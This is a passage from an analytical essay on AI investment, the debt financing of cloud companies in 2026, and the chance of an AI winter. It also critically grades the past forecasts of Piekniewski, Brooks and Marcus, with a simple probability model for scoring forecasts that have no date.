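When venture capitalists pulled back after 2021, the same companies invested in their place. Amazon and Alphabet put money into Anthropic in late 2023, and Burke thought venture totals would "assuredly be much lower" without such deals. Technology giants invested money that the start-ups had committed to spend on cloud computing, so part of each investment came back to the investor as sales. A cloud company can benefit from this arrangement even if the start-up's shares never rise in value, so it is a more patient investor than a venture fund.

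*AI Winter Sets In* anticipated some of this in 2019, arguing that revenue and independence from government would sustain research. It could not have predicted how few companies would provide that support.

### The bill in late 2026

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Its data centre business brought in $107.6 billion, about two and a half times all private investment in AI companies in 2018. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) also reports net income of $65.3 billion and a company forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter.

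These figures rule out a winter in 2026, but they are little help in predicting whether one will follow. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending, which will stay high as long as those companies expect to profit, even if they are wrong.

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, twelve times as much as a year before. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. It had also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can easily pay that if sales keep multiplying, but if they level off it will be in the position that Piekniewski described, with revenue that is large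 but below expectations.

Borrowing makes a disappointment more dangerous. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI during the year, over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Alphabet could carry DeepMind's losses for years because it was spending its own profits, but companies that borrow have to pay bondholders on fixed dates, even if the profits from AI come late.

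The Bank also put the total exposure of six companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this figure combines existing debt with promises such as leases, guarantees and equipment orders, and is not a loss. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part more likely to reach another. For example, if a cloud company funds a start-up that is also its customer and the start-up fails, the cloud company loses both an investment and a source of sales.

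Some investors were already nervous. In *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026) reports the Bank of England's view that share prices still looked high on some measures, despite sharp recent falls over the prospects of AI companies. Earlier in November the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned that markets could overvalue the returns, profits could arrive late, or the public could lose trust. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) also reports that Bailey credited AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up. The first two dangers involve overestimating *X* and underestimating *T*, and self-driving companies suffered from both.

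The halving rule is also less far-fetched than it was. Drive.ai accounted for a tiny fraction of the field's money when it closed. OpenAI's $40 billion round made up about 12% of private investment in 2025, and according to MUFG, a handful of very large rounds made up 30% of that year's venture funding for AI. If one of the leading laboratories failed, the lenders, chip makers and cloud companies behind it would all have to revise their plans at once.

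### Whether a crash would stop research

Share prices can fall without causing a research winter, as they did for internet companies after 2000. In the 1980s, however, the bust in expert systems did spread to research laboratories, and Senator asks what that experience implies for language models. He gives an insider's account of the last winter, in which research money dried up, companies shut down pilot projects, and researchers replaced the term AI in their proposals with phrases such as "decision support".

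He sees some of the same habits now. In the 1980s AI specialists were so scarce that they expected to choose among sponsors, which he thinks put off many who might have supported them later. Researchers are also concentrating on one technique again. The annual conference of the main American AI association had one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. If funders turned against language models, a large share of researchers would have to change subject as well as find new money.

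The case for expecting a research winter is stronger in one respect than in the 1980s, because companies now do so much of the research. Many researchers have left universities for industry, and their employers would probably cut long-term research before products that bring in money. University laboratories could not take over the work, because they cannot afford the computing.

Senator also describes a winter that would start with a disaster rather than in the markets. Companies racing to be first might deploy AI without understanding the risks, causing great loss of money or life. He expects that heavy regulation would follow and that funding for both applications and research would disappear. A financial model of investors would not capture this possibility, but Bailey's remark about public trust raises a similar concern.

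The collapse of the 1980s destroyed AI companies that had little else to sell. Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold software for building expert systems, but customers found that collecting the knowledge to put into it was the main expense. The makers of Lisp workstations depended on a small market of research laboratories. Senator points out that AI hardware is now part of ordinary computing and comes from some of the world's richest companies. Most of the big cloud companies would still have their older businesses after a crash, but also their debts.

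Data centres would still be there after a crash, and their owners would have to rent them out for whatever they could get. Researchers with a little money could then afford more computing than before, at least until the chips wore out or became outdated. Governments might also step in, since a government that sees AI as a contest with a rival has a reason to spend when private investors will not. According to Stanford HAI's index, China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March 2025.

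Senator admits that he hopes for a slow deflation, in which language models become "just another tool" and other ideas get more attention, but he also thinks it far more likely than either extreme. Something similar happened to expert systems when database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. Senator wrote before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which make it harder to believe that language models will become one modest tool among many. The proofs do not settle the financial question, because investors who paid too much for a technology can go bankrupt even if it transforms the world.

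If private investment fell by three-quarters from its 2025 level, as the Nasdaq did after March 2000, about $86 billion a year would remain, twice the 2018 amount. That would keep many researchers employed, though it would buy less than the comparison with 2018 suggests, because training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The drop would still be a winter if it lasted several years and interest fell too, because a winter is a sharp fall from the previous level, however high that was.

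If the large cloud companies can meet their debts, a crash seems more likely to stop the growth in spending than to leave the laboratories without researchers. Piekniewski expected seed financing to disappear long before a winter became official. In late 2026, the capital budgets and bond sales of half a dozen companies would probably show signs of a winter earlier than seed financing would.

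## How the forecasters scored themselves, and how an undated forecast can be tested

In October 2018 Piekniewski promised to revisit his forecast periodically with new evidence. Brooks had already promised to review his whole table every New Year's Day until 2050, and he has kept that promise so far. Marcus also grades his own predictions. Few forecasters do this, and it deserves credit. But people who grade themselves can be too generous, especially when a forecast has no date or concerns what other people will think.

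### Piekniewski's verdict

In May 2021, three years after his forecast, Piekniewski wrote that the boom had lasted longer than he anticipated but that he was "still pretty convinced" it would end. He thought the hype over deep learning was already "deflating pretty strongly". Headlines had become less flashy, and Andrew Ng, who had once seemed to think AI would soon replace radiologists, had become much more cautious.

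The headlines were poor evidence because, as Piekniewski himself noted, the pandemic had pushed most other news aside. His use of hype as evidence was also inconsistent. In 2018 he had argued that strong hype did not count against a coming winter, since hype lags behind events, but in 2021 he counted weak hype in its favour, so no level of hype could count against his forecast.

Investment is a better test. By Stanford HAI's count, private investment in AI roughly doubled in 2021, and the number of newly funded AI companies rose by a third. In *AI winter addendum*, Piekniewski (2018) had expected seed money to dry up long before a winter became official. He could not have known the full-year figures in May 2021, but he did not return to that sign. He also gave no new date or probability, so the forecast was still as hard to test.

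After the release of ChatGPT he wrote about AI again, more harshly. *a mixture of Vatican clergy and the Wizard of Oz*, a blog post about technology hype, quotes him comparing the enthusiasm for AI to religious turmoil, though he allowed that some of the machines "could be useful things". He warned that a "day of judgement of our technocratic elites" might be coming soon. This warning is much vaguer than a forecast of falling funding, and it can't be tested against investment figures. In 2018 he had argued that self-driving cars would not work. He now added that they would be of little use even if they did, because they would not make travel cheaper or faster or relieve congestion.

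### Grading Brooks's predictions about AI

Brooks's predictions are easier to grade because he gave them dates. In his mid-2026 review, Brooks settled every entry dated before 2030, some of them early. The table compares his verdicts on the AI and robotics entries with a stricter reading:

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Right | Already true when he published it |
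| Technical press reports the limits of deep learning | By 2018 | Right | Right |
| Popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Right | Doubtful, since his main example was milder |
| Venture capitalists want more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic, because many learned sooner | Impossible to check |
| Press and researchers drop the Turing test as a measure | No earlier than 2022 | Right | Plausible, but a matter of impression |
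| "Next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right, in 2023 | Half right |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguable |
| Robot that carries a parcel into the house | Deployed no earlier than 2028 | Right, settled early | Very probably right |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, settled early | Very probably right |
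| Dexterous hands, home robots on sale, and machines like a mouse, a dog or a child | 2030 or later | Open | Open |

Brooks published the first of these on 1 January 2018 with a deadline of 2017 and noted beside it that it was already happening, so it was an observation rather than a forecast.

Brooks (2020) judged that the popular press was "still not quite at the tipping point". A year later Brooks wrote "So we are there", and singled out an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That headline is much weaker than a claim that the era of deep learning is over.

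Even a stronger headline would have been weak evidence about the technology. The press noticed the limits of deep learning in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, its most successful product. In the same January 2021 review, Brooks compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and thought its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. Two years later, Loukides (2023) wrote in *Digesting 2022* that ChatGPT had made GPT-3 usable in ways people had not imagined.

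Brooks was harder on himself over his prediction about venture capitalists. In January 2021 he wrote, without giving figures, that many of them had already seen through the hype, before the earliest date he had predicted. He said that letting his frustration with them shape a prediction "was stupid of me". Private investment in AI then doubled within a year, so investors may have learned less than he thought.

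His predictions about robots have held up best. By his account, nobody has shown a robot that can reliably help an elderly person with even one of the tasks he listed, such as getting out of bed. But a "no earlier than" prediction stays correct however long the delay, and he seems to have lost sight of this when he wrote in mid-2026 that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for home robots on sale were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one even in a laboratory. He probably meant that he had expected such robots around those dates. If so, he was too optimistic about robots, even though he is correct on his scorecard.

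By his own scoring, Brooks's clearest miss was his prediction about a conversational agent. In January 2024 he thought half of it had come true, because ChatGPT could talk without falling into obvious patterns but remembered only the current conversation. In January 2026 he still saw no agent with anything like a memory of events. This judgment may be too strict, since ChatGPT could by then draw on earlier conversations, but the strictness counts against his own forecast.

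### Whether language models lie "beyond" deep learning

In January 2024 Brooks decided to "claim victory" for his prediction of a next big thing. Large language models had arrived in 2023, within his range of dates. He had also said in 2018 that someone would already have published the idea, and the paper that introduced the Transformer came out in 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted the claim a few days later.

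An obvious objection is that language models are a product of deep learning, which Brooks does not dispute. In January 2025 he described the Transformer as layer upon layer of linear neurons. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, traced language models back through deep learning to the artificial neurons of 1960.

In January 2022 Brooks named Transformers among the ideas that were exciting people, but complained that all of these ideas seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If nothing else came, he wrote, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. A year later, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*, he thought language models "may find a niche" but expected their novelty to wear off. By January 2024 Transformers had become the next big thing,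 and he did not mention giving himself a bad grade.

Brooks would probably reply that he was predicting what people would agree was the next big thing. In 2022 he described that as whatever replaced deep learning as "the go to hot topic", and by 2023 politicians and journalists were talking about language models. He could add that an old method can count as new. Deep learning was an older method with more layers, and he reckons that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times.

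This reply works for a prediction about fashion in AI, and 2023 was a very good guess at the date, though Brooks admits he was lucky. It does not support the claim that deep learning was reaching its limits. If "beyond deep learning" includes bigger and better-designed deep networks, the prediction would come true even if deep learning never reached a limit.

In the same January 2024 review, Brooks told readers to get their thick coats, because another AI winter might be "just around the corner". He named no year, but IFLScience's headline, *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts*, added one and removed his uncertainty. Private investment in AI rose by 45% in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. In January 2024 Brooks also saw "initial signs" that language models were past peak hype, but two years later he wrote that popular hype was at its peak.

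### Marcus's wall and Marcus's bubble

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that larger models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy, and that progress would require combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Loukides recalled that many people were talking about an AI winter at the start of that year. Private investment fell in 2022, but ChatGPT came out in November.

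Marcus reviewed the essay in early 2025 in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, might work, but he thought he had been right in most other respects. For example, he had expected that if scaling "pure" language models stopped producing gains, several companies would catch up with one another and compete on price, and he pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just forced OpenAI to cut its prices. He acknowledged that he had not really spelled out this prediction until later articles. Price competition is also weak evidence of a wall, because companies cut prices in fast-improving industries too.

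Marcus told Leah Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Nobody disputes that each further gain in prediction takes far more computing power. But models went from failing nearly all of ARC-AGI-2's unfamiliar puzzles in May 2025 to solving nearly all of them in November 2026. That month a mathematician working with Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Marcus can fairly say that these systems are not pure language models. The proof relied on Lean, which checks each step by explicit rules and is the kind of system he had wanted to combine with neural networks. But Claude is still a deep network, and he had claimed in his title that deep learning was hitting the wall.

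Marcus's forecasts about money are easier to check. *First sign of GenAI Winter?* (Marcus, 2024) cited a PitchBook report in June 2024 that seed funding for generative AI had dropped. Piekniewski had named such a drop as an early sign of a winter six years earlier. This was a false alarm for AI as a whole, since the number of newly funded companies rose by 8% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that 2026 would likely be the year "it all falls apart", suddenly or gradually. He reasoned that a language model cannot be reliable without a model of the world, and that unreliability limits profits. He wrote that language models would continue to exist but the economics would never make sense.

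The collapse Marcus predicted had not happened by 5 December 2026. Revenue at Nvidia and Anthropic was still growing fast, although Anthropic's operating loss, the recent fall in AI shares and the Bank of England's concern about debt were signs of strain. Marcus was right that models remain unreliable in places, but he underestimated how much customers would pay for work that they or a computer can check. Because he wrote "likely", one year without a collapse counts against the forecast but does not refute his view of the economics.

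Marcus hedged more in a longer list of predictions for 2026. He wrote that people would come to know 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but that valuations "may go up before they fall". Rising prices in 2026 could not contradict that prediction, which can only be judged in some later year. The largest cloud companies' bond sales for AI more than doubled in 2026, so spending, at least, did not peak in 2025.

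In the same post he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Some of the outcomes he reported are matters of fact, such as that human-level AI had not arrived. Others are judgements that a critic might have scored against him, such as that GPT-5 was "underwhelming" and that the economics "look dubious". He also predicted that he would do worse in 2026, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

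### Postponing, redefining and narrowing

A forecaster can defend a failed forecast by moving the date, redefining a term, or narrowing the claim. Each of these changes can be a reasonable response to new evidence.

In 2021, Piekniewski postponed his predicted deep learning winter. A postponement is fair if the forecaster explains what went wrong with the timing, sets a new date and becomes less confident. Otherwise, the forecaster can keep postponing and never be proved wrong. Irpan's open revision in 2024 of his published odds of human-level AI is a good example. Piekniewski admitted the delay but remained almost as confident as before.

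Brooks redefined "beyond deep learning" to include language models. Changing a definition is fair if the original was unclear and the new one doesn't turn a failed forecast into a successful one. It was fair for Brooks to count taxis with remote operators towards his 50-city prediction, because this made the prediction easier to prove wrong. Redefining "beyond deep learning" was unfair, because he had set the opposite standard two years earlier and the change let him grade his claim about the next big thing as a success.

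Marcus narrowed his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall to the claim that pure language models were reaching diminishing returns. Narrowing a forecast is legitimate if the smaller claim was part of the original and the forecaster openly gives up the rest. Marcus had long argued for hybrid systems, so the smaller claim was not an afterthought. But he gave up very little of the larger one, and a reader who saw only the title of his 2022 essay would have expected far less progress than there was.

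### Scoring a forecast without a date

A forecast with a deadline is fairly simple to score. Thomas Nield's window for a second AI winter ran from December 2020 to December 2023. Investment fell during that period but stayed far above its 2019 level, so he was wrong by the usual definition of a winter. Piekniewski set no deadline, so nobody can prove his forecast wrong on any particular date.

His forecast can still gain or lose credibility if it implies a rough yearly chance. Suppose a winter has the same chance *h* of starting each year. The chance of *n* years without one is then

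(1 − *h*)^*n*.

Eight calendar years, 2019 to 2026, have followed Piekniewski's forecast without a winter. The table gives the chance of this for several values of *h*, with the time by which a winter would be as likely as not to have started:

| Yearly chance of a winter starting | Time until a winter is as likely as not | Chance of eight years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 92% |
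| 5% | 14 years | 66% |
| 10% | 7 years | 43% |
| 20% | 3 years | 17% |
| 30% | 2 years | 6% |

Someone who believed in 2018 that a winter was coming "perhaps sooner rather than later" might have meant a chance of something like 30% a year. The eight years without a winter are about eleven times as likely if the yearly chance is 5% as if it is 30%. A person who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 92%, and their estimate for the coming year would have fallen from 17.5% to about 7%.

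The record distinguishes much less sharply between milder forecasts. It favours a 5% yearly chance of a winter over a 10% chance by only about 1.5 to 1, and "never" over 5% by about the same margin. So far, it counts only slightly against anyone who meant in 2018 that a winter would probably come within a decade or so.

The historical rate of AI winters also appears low. Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, dates the earlier winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Outside those winters, there were about 50 years between the founding workshop of 1956 and 2018 when one could have started. Two did, a rate of about 4% a year. If the 1970s winter does not count, as Haigh argues, the rate is closer to 2%. Both figures are rough because there are so few cases.

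### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that the chance of a winter is the same every year, but a bubble may become more likely to burst as it grows. Suppose the chance was 2% in 2019 and rose by two percentage points every year, to 16% in 2026. The chance of eight years without a winter would then have been about 47%, not much lower than the 66% for a steady 5%, but the chance of a winter in 2027 would be 18%. The lack of a winter since 2018 is therefore weak evidence of whether the boom is safe or becoming steadily more fragile, so debts and revenue matter more for 2027 than the length of the boom.

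It also assumes that no winter has begun in recent years. A winter lasts several years by definition, so nobody could yet recognise one that began in 2026. If only the six years to 2024 count, the odds in favour of the lower rate fall to about 6 to 1, from about 11 to 1.

Whether a winter has occurred also depends on how it is defined. Grunewald defined one as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI, and put the chance of it happening by 2030 at 5%, or less than 1% a year. He was answering William Eden, who had forecast a winter because he thought AI was too unreliable and looked like "a classic bubble scenario". In Stanford HAI's figures, private investment fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, but the wider total of corporate investment fell by 44%. With a slightly lower threshold and the wider series, this fall would have counted as a winter, even though ChatGPT was taking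 off at the time. A testable forecast therefore needs to name its data series too.

A yes-or-no model also can't represent near misses. Without language models, investment after 2021 might have stayed low for much longer. Piekniewski's reasoning could have been better than the outcome suggests, although he gets no credit because the winter did not happen.

### Todd's review of later forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", a review of 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic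 to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had also been too cautious, predicting that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

These forecasts came with numbers and dates, so Todd could measure how far each one missed and in which direction, which nobody can do for "sooner rather than later". But Todd's review covers a much later period than the winter forecasts of 2018 and 2019, and AI was improving very quickly during that period. A similar review of self-driving cars from 2017 to 2021 would have found company leaders far too optimistic and the sceptics nearly right. Also, revenue and benchmark scores measure how fast AI is advancing, while Marcus's warning for 2026 was about whether the profits would justify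 the investment. Companies can have borrowed too much even if their revenue beats every forecast.
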